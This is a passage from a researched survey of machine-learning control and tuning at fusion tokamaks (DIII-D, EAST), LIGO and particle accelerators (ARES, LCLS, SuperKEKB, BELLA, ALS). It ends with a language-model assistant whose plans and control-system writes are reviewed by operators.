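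There is less evidence from tokamaks with superconducting coils, which generally cannot change their currents as quickly as copper ones. In a survey of vertical-control methods, Xing and colleagues list PID and model-based controllers at one such machine, EAST in Hefei, but no learned controller in use. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues trained a network for the start of an EAST shot and demonstrated it in simulation in October 2026. In a 1.2-second run, the network takes over a small plasma, raises its current and density, and brings it to its intended shape. The researchers want to use the network to plan shots, because engineers now have to retune a controller for each new plan they simulate.

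### Tearing instabilities

The magnetic field lines in a tokamak wind around the ring and form nested surfaces that hold the heat in. In a tearing instability, the lines on one surface break and rejoin into closed structures called magnetic islands. Heat escapes across the islands, the pressure falls, and the plasma may disrupt. The instability often forms at the q = 2 surface, where a field line goes around the ring twice for each turn around its cross-section. According to SciTechDaily, traditional controllers can identify a tearing instability only after it has begun, and suppressing it then can greatly reduce the plasma's performance.

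Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, tried to prevent the instability at DIII-D. They first trained a model on past shots to predict the plasma's pressure and the likelihood of tearing, T. They then trained a controller in that model with a two-part reward:

R = β_N if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise

Here β_N is the plasma pressure adjusted for the magnetic field and the plasma current, and k is a threshold that people choose. When T is below k, the reward rises with pressure. When T is above k, the reward is negative regardless of pressure, so the controller must first reduce the risk. For example, with k = 0.5 and T = 0.7, the reward is −0.2.

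On the tokamak, the controller adjusted the total power of the heating beams and the triangularity of the plasma. It kept the estimated risk below the threshold while the pressure stayed high. A comparison shot under conventional control developed a tearing instability and disrupted. Nuclear Engineering International's *Researchers use AI to stabilise nuclear fusion reactions* gives the warning time as up to 300 milliseconds. The comparison involved only a few shots. The estimated risk came from the team's own model, so a low estimate is weaker evidence about the plasma than whether the instability appeared.

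### PACMAN's route from measurement to command

*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* lists the 2024 controller as one of nine applications of PACMAN, the framework for running learned models in the tokamak's control system. *Nuclear Fusion* published the paper in July 2026, after a preprint in November 2025. PACMAN's developers had found that most machine-learning tools for fusion were stand-alone demonstrations, according to Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026). They wanted to let researchers add a model without building a new control program for it. Installing the first model took months and the second a couple of days, according to one of the lead developers in SciTechDaily.

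PACMAN is at the top of a three-level hierarchy. It might decide, for example, how much beam power the plasma should receive. Programs on the middle level turn this into an on-off pattern for each beam, and can reject requests that exceed their configured limits. The lowest level calculates exact hardware commands, such as the voltage for a power supply. The preprint compares the hierarchy to control-room staff: experimenters request a plasma, physics operators judge whether it is possible, and engineers look after the equipment.

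The first of the four stages in each PACMAN cycle collects measurements and checks them for errors. Magnetic measurements arrive more than once a millisecond, while fitted profiles of temperature and rotation take 20 milliseconds. The program checks, for example, that the calculation of the plasma's shape reached a solution, that the temperatures are above zero, and that the data are recent. To save time and memory, it keeps only the readings from the latest cycle.

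In the second stage, learned models use these measurements to estimate the current state of the plasma or predict how it will change. Each model prepares its own inputs and usually does not run if an essential measurement is faulty. Models cannot pass results to one another within this stage, so none has to wait for another. If one model needs another's output, the developers combine the two and treat them as a single model.

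Controllers in the third stage turn the estimates into requests for beam power, microwave power, gas or magnetic fields. Some follow fixed rules, such as "redirect one microwave source if the risk exceeds 10%", and others search for the best combination of settings. In a fully learned controller, a network in the second stage chooses the settings, and the third stage only converts them into a form the next program accepts.

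The fourth stage checks for conflicts and applies limits. According to the preprint, if two controllers send conflicting commands, PACMAN sends neither and informs the operators. This is cruder than SciTechDaily's description of the stage as resolving conflicting instructions, and the developers call it naive. A later version might let one controller set the main level of beam power while another adds a small correction. After the conflict check, PACMAN holds each remaining command between a minimum and a maximum. These limits cover the gas valves, beam power, microwave power, mirror angles and the currents in some magnetic coils. Many of them already exist at lower levels, and the developers repeat them as a second barrier.

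Sending nothing after an error is also risky, because some plasmas need constant correction. The developers acknowledge that inaction can be more dangerous than a bad action. They suggest that future versions could start a planned shutdown of the plasma instead.

According to SciTechDaily, a full cycle typically takes about 20 milliseconds. The developers aimed for 5 to 50 milliseconds. That is fast enough for most instabilities they want to control, but too slow for a sudden vertical displacement, which can develop in less than a millisecond.

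### Five experiments at DIII-D

The preprint describes five uses of the framework in detail. The table gives each model's run time and the cycle time or time limit its task required.

| Task | Equipment commanded | Model run time | Cycle or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise pressure and form an insulating layer | Heating beams, microwaves | 0.8 ms | 50 ms |
| Avoid tearing instabilities | Microwave mirrors | 0.6 ms | under 10 ms |
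| Predict bursts at the plasma's edge | None directly | 0.2 ms | 2 ms |
| Suppress waves caused by fast particles | Heating beams | 0.65 ms | about 5 ms |
| Control density and rotation profiles | Heating beams, microwaves, gas | 15 ms | 20 ms |

In the first experiment, a reinforcement-learning controller set all the heating commands within fixed limits. It had to make the plasma's pressure follow a target and to create a transport barrier, a layer inside the plasma that slows the escape of heat. One network estimated the state of the barrier and selected one of three others to set the microwave power and the beam power near and away from the plasma's centre. The researchers had trained these networks in RAPTOR, a physics simulator.

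The edge-burst experiment dealt with sudden bursts of energy that sometimes occur in a type of plasma normally free of them. Physicists do not yet have a simple model that predicts these bursts. A network trained on more than a decade of such shots estimated the risk and passed it to a separate, existing program, which decided what to do. The network's median warning time was about 100 milliseconds.

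To control the waves, the developers paired a learned detector with a very simple rule. The detector looked for five kinds of wave in measurements of the electrons' microwave emission, but the developers let only the two kinds that it recognised best affect the beams. The change in beam power was a fixed multiple of the difference between the target and the detected strength:

ΔP = K_P (A_target − A_detected)

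People chose the multiplier K_P and the target, and there were limits on the beam power and how fast it could change. A physicist can therefore trace every change in power to one number from the detector. The team tested this controller while the plasma current was rising, when these waves usually appear.

The profile controller took the longest to run because it solved an optimisation problem in every cycle. A network compressed the temperature, density and rotation profiles into about ten numbers whose changes follow nearly linear equations. The controller then calculated which heating and gas settings would move those numbers toward the researchers' targets. The network took 4 milliseconds to run, and the calculation took up to 10 milliseconds. In experiments, the controller followed targets for rotation and density at 33 points across the plasma.

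These experiments show that quite different models can run in the tokamak's control system within their time limits. They provide less evidence about whether the learned controllers outperform conventional ones, because the preprint gives no common measure of performance for the five and leaves most of the detailed results to separate papers, several of which were still in preparation. SciTechDaily reports that PACMAN steered and powered all six of DIII-D's gyrotrons, the sources of its microwave beams, at the same time. One of its developers said that no earlier algorithm could find the best way to do this, but the article does not compare PACMAN with a simpler scheme.

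### How early the tearing warning came

*Interpreting AI for Fusion* (Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail about the tearing experiment. The team trained the predictor on 6,050 past shots, of which 1,476 had developed the instability. They used survival regression, a method that medical statisticians use to estimate how long patients will live, to estimate the probability that a tearing instability will begin within a chosen period. They withheld the magnetic signals that reveal an instability already under way, because the model might otherwise have learned to detect tearing instead of predicting it.

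On past shots, the model's area under the ROC curve was 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. During the experiment, the first gyrotron's beam moved from its normal target to the q = 2 surface when the predicted risk passed 10%, the second's at 20%, and so on. The microwaves drive a current there that can keep the surface from tearing. PACMAN smoothed the risk estimate over time so that one bad reading would not move the steering mirrors.

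The experiment took 11 shots. The outcomes of ten were as follows:

| Shots | Conditions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 199597–199599 | Reference shot and two more | Unstable, as predicted |
| 199600–199601 | Extra microwave power | Stable, as predicted |
| 199602–199603 | Lower plasma current | Unstable, not predicted |
| 199605–199607 | Unstable conditions, automatic steering | Instability avoided |

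The researchers report that the predictions succeeded in nine of 11 shots (82%). They also report that automatic steering prevented the instability in all three shots listed for it. In both failed predictions, another kind of instability came first and triggered the tearing. The model had no measurements that would have revealed this, and the researchers suggest adding magnetic signals to future versions.

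The sources differ on how early the warning came. SciTechDaily gives about 200 milliseconds. For the reference shot, Farre-Kaga and colleagues show a prediction at 2.3 seconds and an instability at 2.7, a lead of 400 milliseconds, but elsewhere in the paper they give 500. In their tests on past data, most warnings came more than 500 milliseconds ahead. *AI-Driven Event Prediction and Fault-Resilient Plasma Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, 2026) gives the same figure. The team needed about 200 milliseconds to redirect the microwaves and affect the plasma, so even the shortest of these warnings left enough time.

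A later paper, *A general extractor for coherent patterns across time-frequency measurements* (2026), used a different program to search the recorded measurements for waves and instabilities. In shot 199607, one of the three steered shots, the program flagged renewed tearing activity at 3.4 seconds, after the microwaves had suppressed the instability. Farre-Kaga and colleagues count an instability only if the magnetic fluctuations exceed a set strength for 50 milliseconds, so weaker activity could appear only in the later analysis. The steering may therefore have kept the instability small without eliminating it.

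### A mirror at LIGO

LIGO detects gravitational waves from events such as black hole collisions by measuring tiny changes in the distances between its mirrors. Even the strongest waves have the same effect as moving a mirror by about 10⁻¹⁹ metres. Tides and ground vibrations are about 13 orders of magnitude larger. The mirrors hang from a series of pendulums that filter out most vibration above 10 Hz, but below about 3 Hz a feedback system has to hold their angles steady. This system must also counter the pressure of the intense laser light, which can make the mirrors unstable.

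This feedback also adds noise. Between 10 and 30 Hz, the angle sensors register far more sensor noise than real motion, and a controller that responds to the noise shakes the mirrors. Astronomers want to observe in this range, partly because doing so could give them earlier warning of colliding neutron stars. Weaker feedback adds less noise but may let ground vibrations through or allow the mirrors to become unstable.

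Buchli, Tracey and colleagues (2025), in *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping*, trained a network for the angle loop that is hardest to stabilise. It controls a tilting motion common to the mirrors in LIGO's two arms. The reward in Deep Loop Shaping depends on how strongly the system responds at different frequencies. One filter measures whether the mirrors stay aligned, a second measures control activity between 8 and 30 Hz, and a third covers frequencies above 40 Hz. The program converts each result into a score between 0 and 1 and multiplies them:

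r = s₁ × s₂ × s₃

Because the reward multiplies the scores, excellent alignment cannot make up for noisy control. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.63, but their product is only 0.08. The TCV reward prevented the same kind of trade-off by giving the most weight to the worst score.

The team trained the network in a simulation based on measurements of LIGO, varying the ground vibration and the mirrors' instability between runs. They then fixed the network's parameters and removed the random variation in its commands. After further simulated tests, they replaced the existing controller at the observatory in Livingston, Louisiana, with the network, which had sole control of the loop.

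In one run of more than ten minutes, the network cut the noise from this loop more than thirtyfold between 10 and 30 Hz, and up to a hundredfold in parts of that range. At low frequencies, it kept the mirrors about as steady as the standard controller did. The researchers recorded the standard controller before and after the run, so a change in ground vibration is less likely to explain the difference. Including other tests, the network ran on the instrument for well over an hour. Its noise varied somewhat over time, which can make signals harder to identify, but the team judged that the overall reduction outweighed this.

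The thirtyfold reduction applies only to the noise from one control loop. LIGO's total noise has many other sources and did not fall by that factor. Google DeepMind (2025) proposes using the method on all of the mirror control loops, and LIGO relies on thousands of control systems altogether. A neural network may not be essential. In simulation, Buchli and colleagues also designed conventional linear controllers with similar predicted performance, but judged them unfit for the observatory because the controllers reacted too aggressively and were themselves unstable. The test on the real instrument compared the neural network only with LIGO's existing controller.

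### Machines with more to lose

None of these trials is long enough to measure how often a learned controller fails. If a controller completes n independent and similar runs without a failure, the true chance of failure per run could, at 95% confidence, still be as high as

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This limit is 63% for the three steered shots in the tearing experiment and 26% for ten shots. Xing and colleagues cite a survey of JET, a large European tokamak, where better planning of shots reduced the disruption rate from about 15% to below 4%. A team would need 74 shots without a disruption to show that a new controller keeps the rate below 4%, and 299 to show that it keeps the rate below 1%.

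A disruption can do far more damage in a large tokamak than in a small one, so operators of large machines have less room to learn from failures. The tearing predictor had 1,476 unstable shots to learn from, and no one would deliberately produce that many on a machine they might damage. Teams could instead train on simulations or on data from smaller tokamaks. The pressure controller in PACMAN is somewhat encouraging because its training method moved from one machine to another, although each machine still needed its own network. The design was first developed for DEMO, a planned fusion power plant, and the researchers then trained a similar version for DIII-D.

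Longer plasmas would also give people fewer chances to correct a poor controller. At DIII-D, each shot lasts only seconds, and physicists can adjust the controller before the next one. A power plant would have to hold its plasma for much longer without such a pause. Rothstein also expects neutrons in such a plant to degrade its sensors and other equipment, which would make bad data more common.

Large plasmas generally change more slowly than small ones, which would give a learned controller more time to calculate and an automatic safeguard more time to act. To benefit from this, a large tokamak would need a safe response when its sensors fail. PACMAN currently responds by stopping its commands. Its developers plan a shutdown response but have not yet built it.

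## Automatic tuning tested on particle accelerators

A tuning algorithm works in separate trials, unlike the learned controllers at DIII-D and LIGO. Each trial on a real accelerator uses beam time, so the number of trials matters as much as the quality of the final beam.

### Why tuning takes so long

The settings of an accelerator affect one another. A quadrupole magnet that squeezes the beam horizontally spreads it vertically, so operators have to balance several of them. If the beam passes through a quadrupole off-centre, the magnet also deflects it, so changing the focusing moves the beam and changes its size. Trying every combination would take far too long, because even five magnets with ten possible values each give 100,000.

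The measurements are also noisy. At SuperKEKB, an electron–positron collider in Japan, the injection efficiency (the share of incoming particles that the ring captures) typically has an uncertainty of 2 to 2.5%. With 2% noise, an operator would need about 32 readings at each of two settings to detect a 1% difference between them with reasonable confidence. According to *Implementation and Deployment of an Injection Tuning Tool Using Bayesian Optimization* (2025), noise of this size often causes the downhill simplex method to fail. This older method, also known as Nelder–Mead, keeps a small group of settings and repeatedly replaces the worst one, so a reading that is too good by chance can send the search in the wrong direction.

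The best settings change as the machine drifts, and returning to an earlier setting may not bring back the earlier beam. One reason is hysteresis, in which the iron core of a magnet retains some magnetisation, so the field depends partly on past currents.

The Linac Coherent Light Source (LCLS) at SLAC, an X-ray laser, changes its configuration several times a day. After each change, operators tune dozens of settings. *Bayesian optimization of a free-electron laser* (2019) notes that this work cuts into the time allotted to each experiment. Tuning the LCLS injector by hand can often take hours, according to *Leveraging Prior Mean Models for Faster Bayesian Optimization of Particle Accelerators* (2024).

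Operators usually aim for a beam that is good enough rather than the best possible one. *Network Models of Expertise in the Complex Task of Operating Particle Accelerators* (2024) describes how the LCLS team sets an acceptable brightness based on past data, the current configuration and the time available. An algorithm that reaches this threshold quickly can leave more time for the experiment than one that searches longer for a slightly brighter beam.

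### How Bayesian optimisation chooses a trial

Bayesian optimisation starts with a few trials, often at random settings. The program then fits the results with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a predicted score, μ, and an uncertainty, σ, for every setting, including untried ones. The model assumes that similar settings give similar results, and a function called the kernel specifies how quickly the similarity fades as the settings move apart.

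A single measurement is enough to show how the model works. Suppose that, before any trial, the model predicts a score of 0 with an uncertainty of 1 at every setting. One trial then gives a score y, with measurement noise of variance s². At another setting, whose score has a correlation of ρ with the first according to the kernel, the model now predicts:

μ = ρy / (1 + s²)  and  σ² = 1 − ρ² / (1 + s²)

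Without noise, the prediction for a nearby setting with ρ = 0.9 is 0.9y, with an uncertainty of 0.44. For a distant setting with ρ = 0.1, the prediction is only 0.1y and the uncertainty is 0.99, so the trial gives almost no information about it. If s² = 0.25, the prediction at the tested setting is 0.8y, with an uncertainty of 0.45, because noise may account for part of the reading. With more trials, the same calculation uses matrices.

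A rule called the acquisition function then picks the next trial. One common version adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the prediction:

score = μ + κσ

People choose κ. A high value favours exploring uncertain settings, and a low value favours settings that already look good. The table compares two settings with κ = 2 and gives their predicted beam loss, the amount of beam that strays from its path.

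| Setting | Predicted quality | Quality score (μ + 2σ) | Predicted loss | Cautious loss bound (μ + 2σ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 ± 0.2 | 5.4 | 0.5 ± 0.1 | 0.7 |
| B | 4.5 ± 1.0 | 6.5 | 0.6 ± 0.3 | 1.2 |

Going by quality alone, the program tries B next. A has the better prediction, but B could turn out to be much better, and a trial there would reveal more. With κ below 0.625, the program would choose A. Suppose the trial lowers the prediction for B to 4.4, with an uncertainty of 0.3. B's score then falls to 5.0, and the program tries A next. The program repeats this cycle until it runs out of trials, then returns to the best setting it has found.

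### Adding a safety limit

In constrained Bayesian optimisation, the program fits another Gaussian process to a quantity that must stay within a limit. Suppose that beam loss must not exceed 1.0. As a precaution, the program adds twice the uncertainty to the predicted loss. For B, this gives 0.6 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.2, so the program rejects B even though its predicted loss is below the limit. For A, it gives 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.7, so the program tries A.

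Any guarantee of safety depends on the model being right. The real beam loss must change as smoothly as the kernel assumes. If it rises suddenly, such as when the edge of the beam hits the pipe wall, measurements at nearby settings may give no warning. The noise estimate must be realistic, and the machine must not have drifted since the earlier trials. The search must also start from a setting known to be safe, and the monitors must measure the losses that matter.

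Even a correct model leaves some risk. If its errors follow a normal distribution, a setting whose cautious bound is exactly at the limit has a 2.3% chance of exceeding it. In 50 independent trials at such settings, the chance of at least one violation would be 68%. Most trials are well inside the limit, so the real risk is usually lower. A larger κ in the loss bound reduces the risk but also rules out more good settings. Such an algorithm can reduce how often a machine trips, but the machine still needs interlocks.

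At SwissFEL, an X-ray laser in Switzerland, the constrained method raised the beam intensity by adjusting up to 40 settings within safety constraints. *Positron sources* (2022) reports that the method consistently did better than the usual settings. Roussel, Gonzalez-Aguilera and colleagues (2021), in *Turn-key constrained parameter space exploration for particle accelerators using Bayesian active learning*, adapted Bayesian optimisation to measure how a beam responds across its range of settings. Scanning a regular grid becomes impractical for this when there are many settings.

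### Two algorithms on the same accelerator

*Reinforcement learning-trained optimisers and Bayesian optimisation for online particle accelerator tuning* (Kaiser, Xu and colleagues, 2024) directly compared two algorithms on the real ARES, the small accelerator at DESY that was simulated for the language-model tests. Both algorithms were given the five-magnet task from those tests. The error was the average difference from the target across four numbers, the beam's position and size in each direction.

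One algorithm was a small neural network that had been trained on the task for six million steps in a simulator. At each step, it received the measured beam, the target and the magnet settings, and returned changes to the settings. Its reward depended on how much the error fell, and any increase in error counted double. The other was Bayesian optimisation, which learned about the machine from scratch in every trial, starting with five random settings.

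The team ran both algorithms, one straight after the other, on 22 target beams. The runs took place on nine days over an 82-day period, so they covered a range of machine conditions. The team allowed the network 50 steps for each beam and Bayesian optimisation 75. The step counts below include only runs that reached the target, which was an average error below 40 micrometres.

| Test | Algorithm | Median final error | Median steps to target | Runs reaching target |
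|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, 300 beams | Trained network | 4 µm | 7 | 92% |
| Simulator, 300 beams | Bayesian optimisation | 45 µm | 40 | 43% |
| ARES, 22 beams | Trained network | 24 µm | 12 | 55% |
| ARES, 22 beams | Bayesian optimisation | 44 µm | 45 | 45% |

Bayesian optimisation and the network both did much better in the simulator than Nelder–Mead, whose median final error was 270 micrometres. Bayesian optimisation performed about equally well on the machine, but the network lost much of its lead over it there. The screen cannot measure errors much below 20 micrometres, which explains part of the change. Kaiser and colleagues also found it hard to move a network from the simulator to the machine. Many earlier versions performed well in simulation, but some did not work at all on ARES.

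The network produced the better beam in 13 of the 22 trials. If the two algorithms were equally good, the network would do so in at least 13 trials about 26% of the time, so this count alone is weak evidence that it finds better beams. Its speed advantage is much clearer, at 12 steps compared with 45.

The starting conditions favoured Bayesian optimisation. Before each session, the team centred the beam in the quadrupoles so that it would stay on the screen when the search began. If the beam is off the screen, Bayesian optimisation has no useful score to learn from and may take many arbitrary steps before the beam reappears. The network could usually bring it back within a few steps. The researchers estimate from simulations that without centring, the results would have been 5 to 33% worse for the network and 12 to 121% worse for Bayesian optimisation.

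On the real magnets, Bayesian optimisation's larger back-and-forth changes increased the effects of hysteresis. When the program returned to the best setting it had found, the error differed from the earlier reading by a median of 11 micrometres and at most 42. Erratic changes sometimes caused glitches in the magnets' power supplies. A possible remedy is proximal biasing, which makes the algorithm prefer settings close to the current ones.

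Neither algorithm ever left the beam worse than it was at the start. With no such failure in 22 runs on the machine, the true failure rate could still be as high as 13% at 95% confidence. In some runs, both algorithms did much worse than usual, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

An earlier version of the study, *Learning to Do or Learning While Doing* (Kaiser, Eichler and colleagues, 2023), includes simulated faults. When the incoming beam changed suddenly after 40 steps, the network restored the target beam in about as many steps as it had needed to reach it the first time. The model used in Bayesian optimisation became wrong because it still relied on the 40 measurements from before the change. The network also recovered when a quadrupole failed partway through, although it had not been trained on such failures. In rare cases, its commands made the beam oscillate around the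 target, and the team did not find out why.

The network is fast, but its developers need a fast simulator, a carefully designed reward, and time to make the training carry over to the real machine. It also relies on a correct calibration of the beam energy, which Bayesian optimisation does not need. Kaiser and colleagues recommend a trained network for tasks that operators repeat often on a stable machine, and Bayesian optimisation for new machines or occasional tasks.

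Bayesian optimisation can also use existing data. In simulation, the team gave it 100 measurements from a similar task, and it needed fewer steps when the old and new tasks were closely related. Simulated data that was a poor match for the machine helped at first but later kept the search at worse settings.

### X-ray lasers and comparisons with operators

An X-ray free-electron laser sends a dense electron beam through long rows of magnets, where the electrons give off intense X-ray pulses. The pulses are brighter when the quadrupole magnets focus the beam well, so operators tune these magnets. *Bayesian optimization of a free-electron laser* describes tests of Bayesian optimisation on groups of quadrupoles during live tuning at LCLS.

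X-ray laser teams had already automated some of this work with simpler methods. *Automatic tuning of Free Electron Lasers* (2017) reports that an empirical procedure often performed about as well as an experienced operator on routine tasks. The procedure also worked on other linear accelerators and on storage rings, for example to increase the current injected into the Siberia-2 ring. The potential benefit was saving operators' time, because the hardware ultimately limits beam quality.

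To shorten the search at LCLS, *Leveraging Prior Mean Models for Faster Bayesian Optimization of Particle Accelerators* proposes that the program start from the predictions of an existing model instead of the same value everywhere. If m is the existing model's prediction for a new setting and m₁ its prediction for the tested one, the formula for one measurement becomes:

μ = m + ρ(y − m₁) / (1 + s²)

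The trials then only have to correct the model's errors. This should help most at facilities that often switch between related configurations, such as LCLS and Argonne's heavy-ion accelerator ATLAS. But if the model is wrong about where the best settings are, the search starts in the wrong place.

On ARES, the trained network consistently produced beams comparable to those of expert operators in less time. Xu, Boltz and colleagues (2022) used Bayesian optimisation to adjust up to nine settings for filling the storage ring at the Karlsruhe Research Accelerator in Germany (*Bayesian Optimization of the Beam Injection Process into a Storage Ring*). It outperformed manual tuning and Nelder–Mead, in simulation and on the machine.

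The Karlsruhe team also gave the model context variables, which are measurements that the program takes into account but does not control. Some electrons in a bunch are lost because they scatter off one another. Without the context variables, the program might attribute these losses to a magnet setting. Including them made the process easier to control and more robust.

The Advanced Light Source reports a faster result from a project on automatic alignment. The researchers tested their system on two X-ray beamlines, on an electron beam at Brookhaven, and in a simulation. In one case, the system took five minutes to find an alignment that doubled the beam's intensity compared with manual alignment. This large gain is the best case from a small set of tests, and its size depends on how good the manual alignment was.

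### Predicting where a laser will point

BELLA, a laser facility at Berkeley Lab, needs corrections that anticipate each pulse rather than a search for better settings. It is developing laser-plasma accelerators, in which an intense laser pulse makes a wave in a plasma and the wave accelerates electrons over a short distance. If the laser pulse misses its target, the electron beam shifts too. Vibrations in the building and the mirrors move BELLA's focus by more than 10 micrometres from pulse to pulse, and the focal spot is only 50 to 60 micrometres wide.

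The main laser fires once a second, which is too seldom to track vibrations of tens of hertz. A weak pilot beam follows the same path 1,000 times a second, so a camera can record the motion between the main pulses. The difficulty is the correcting mirror, which takes 20 milliseconds to reach a new position. If a feedback system corrects the latest measured error, but the correction arrives after a delay τ, a vibration of frequency f leaves an error of this size, relative to the original vibration:

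2 |sin(πfτ)|

A correction delayed by 20 milliseconds leaves a quarter of a 2 Hz vibration. At 25 Hz, the beam has swung to the opposite side by the time the mirror moves, so the correction doubles the error.

Amodio, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pointing stabilization of a 1 Hz high-power laser via machine learning*, trained a neural network on 100 seconds of pilot-beam data to predict the beam's position 20 milliseconds ahead. In each one-second cycle, the network receives the positions measured between 380 and 980 milliseconds and predicts where the next main pulse would land. Just before the pulse arrives, a mirror moves to cancel the predicted error.

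The team recorded the laser for 30 minutes without correction and then for 30 minutes with it. Horizontal jitter fell 65%, from 13.1 to 4.6 micrometres, and vertical jitter fell 47%, from 14.8 to 7.9 micrometres. The reductions predicted from offline tests were about 75% and 62%. The researchers attribute the shortfall mainly to sources of error such as communication delays between the computer and the hardware.

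Jitter was somewhat higher than usual during the uncorrected half-hour. In an earlier recording of about 35 hours, jitter averaged 10.15 micrometres horizontally and 11.82 vertically. The corrected values are about 55% and 33% below those averages. The team switched the correction on only once, so a change in the vibrations could account for part of the improvement.

The experiment compared using the network with using no correction. The closest comparison with conventional feedback comes from a smaller BELLA beamline, where a commercial stabiliser reduced the jitter from 0.65 to 0.37 camera pixels. In a simulation using data from that beamline, the network reduced the jitter to 0.23 pixels, but the simulation did not include communication delays.

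Amodio and colleagues worked with pulses of about 30 millijoules, whereas BELLA can deliver more than 40 joules, over 1,000 times as much. They plan to use the method at full energy and to stabilise the beam at the accelerator's target. Another Berkeley experiment tested only the prediction of the laser's position. According to Berkeley Lab, a network predicted the position on the smaller beamline to within 2 micrometres, for a beam with a radius of 34 micrometres. It was still that accurate on data from the following day.

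### Starting the ALS injector

Berkeley Lab reports that an automated program recently started the Advanced Light Source's injector from cold. After a shutdown, the injector's magnets and radio-frequency equipment may no longer give a usable beam at their old settings, so operators have to recover the beam before they can improve it. The program works in stages and checks the beam's charge after each stage before starting the next. Another procedure starts from settings known to work and searches a narrower range for improvements. Both limit the size of each change and use learned constraints. In initial studies, they reached settings comparable to the operators' in less time, and the results varied less from run to run.

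In May, Martino (2026) presented a controller that switches between several optimisation methods according to the task. It must balance competing aims, such as transmitting more charge and keeping the electrons' energies close together. It gives old measurements less weight because the injector drifts. It also occasionally searches more widely, which helps when it stops making progress.

### From demonstrations to daily use

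Daily tuning relies mostly on people and older algorithms. In January 2025, Kaiser and colleagues wrote in their study of language models that experienced operators still often tune accelerators by hand. They listed Nelder–Mead, extremum seeking, genetic algorithms and robust conjugate direction search as the automatic methods that facilities had adopted for daily use. Newer methods were spreading slowly because each new task needed specialists in both accelerator physics and optimisation.

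Bayesian optimisation has come closer to routine use than the other learning methods. Xu and colleagues reported in 2022 that the team at the Karlsruhe accelerator used it regularly, and that it had helped them restart the machine after installing new injection magnets. The Advanced Photon Source included it in the baseline plan for commissioning its upgraded storage ring, the first time machine learning had been part of such a plan there. Kuklev, Emery and colleagues list uses that include improving transmission through the injector and enlarging the range of positions and momenta at which particles survive in the ring.

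The Photon Source team had earlier adapted the method for long-term use. In *Online Accelerator Tuning with Adaptive Bayesian Optimization*, Kuklev, Borland and colleagues describe a version that models how individual devices drift and favours recent measurements. This addresses the weakness found in the simulated tests of ARES, where old measurements misled the algorithm after the beam changed.

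At SuperKEKB, developers have tested a Bayesian injection tool that assists the operators. They required that it not degrade existing performance, even when it finds no improvement. This matters on a collider that is already taking data, because a failed search could reduce the number of collisions.

There is less evidence that the trained network at ARES, the laser correction at BELLA and the ALS start-up are in routine use. Berkeley Lab (2025) says that BELLA uses machine-learning models to stabilise its laser and electron beams, but the published pointing test was a proof of principle at low energy. *A Start To End Machine Learning Approach To Maximize Scientific Throughput* (Mishra, Seaberg and colleagues, 2025) outlines a broader plan for LCLS at SLAC, in which a chain of learned models would connect the electron injector, the X-ray optics and the detectors. SLAC was still developing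 this strategy in 2025. A change that brightens the electron beam can make the X-rays less useful at the sample, and tuning the whole chain together could prevent this.

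## Language-model agents in accelerator control rooms

Several laboratories have begun to give language-model agents control-room work for which no one has listed the possible settings in advance, as a tuning algorithm requires. When an unfamiliar fault appears, or a physicist wants a measurement that comes up once a year, someone has to find the relevant process variables, fetch their past values, write a script, run it and plot the result.

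One of the first language-model agents in an accelerator control room was GAIA, a prototype that Frank Mayet of the DESY laboratory described in 2024. It ran at a research and development linear accelerator, where it could consult logbooks, start control routines and support operators in their procedures. Hellert and colleagues say Mayet's advice guided the early work on agents at the Advanced Light Source (ALS), which led to the Accelerator Assistant. They describe the Assistant as the first language-model system to carry out a multi-stage physics experiment on a working synchrotron light source.

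### The request

The published experiment concerned insertion devices, which are rows of magnets above and below the beam that make the electrons wiggle and give off X-rays. Changing the gap between the rows changes the X-rays but also affects how the ring focuses the electrons. The physicists wanted to know whether the beam's vertical size showed hysteresis, meaning its size at a given gap would depend on whether the gap was closing or opening. This measurement needs its own script, but it is made too rarely for anyone to have built a dedicated program.

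In a one-paragraph prompt, the user asked for the smallest and largest gap of every insertion device over the past three days, and then for a script to move each device from its largest gap to its smallest and back while measuring the vertical beam size at beamline 3.1. The user specified 30 points across the range, a 5-second wait after each move, five readings at five per second, and a plot of beam size against gap.

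The user had therefore already made most of the experimental decisions in the request, choosing the quantity to measure, the instrument, the settling time and the number of readings. The agent had to work out which variables the request referred to and write code to carry out the procedure.

### Choosing tools and planning ahead

The Assistant first condenses the conversation into a short description of the task. It then selects its tools, which include programs for retrieving archived data, operating the machine and drawing plots. For each tool, the language model decides yes or no whether it is relevant to the task, using a prompt that includes a few worked examples for that tool. Only the tools judged relevant go on to the next stage.

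This filter shortens the instructions that the planner has to read. Language models learn little about any one accelerator in training, so every tool needs a detailed explanation. If 40 tools each had a 500-word description, the planner would have to read 20,000 words before each task, but only 3,000 if the filter selected six. The laboratory can therefore add tools without overloading the planner. If the filter rejects a tool that the task needs, the planner cannot use it, but the software can repeat the selection after an error.

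Next, the language model writes a complete plan before any tool runs. In *Osprey*, Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc (2025) contrast this with the common ReAct method, in which an agent chooses each action after seeing the result of the previous one. ReAct works well for simple tasks, but in longer ones the agent may lose track of the goal, call tools in a poor order or overlook something that a later step needs. For example, an agent that started moving the insertion devices before finding the variable for beam size would disturb the beam needlessly.

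The plan lists what each step needs and what it produces. In the ALS experiment, the scan needed the gap limits, the limits came from archived data, and the archive request needed variable names and dates. A person can read, edit or reject the plan before anything on the machine changes. Operators can turn this review on or off, but the ALS always requires their approval for every write to the control system. If a step fails, the software retries it a limited number of times or asks for a new plan.

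### From words to channels

A small, fast language model converted "last three days" into exact dates. Finding the right variables among the more than 230,000 at the Advanced Light Source (ALS) was harder because only specialists recognise the names.

The Assistant's PV Finder searches a database of about 10,000 important variables rather than all of these names. The developers took the variables from the MATLAB Middle Layer, a software package used at most synchrotron light sources. Using this smaller set cuts the search by a factor of 23 and gives the language model entries that people have already sorted by subsystem. But the PV Finder cannot find a variable that is missing from the database, which could matter most in an unusual fault.

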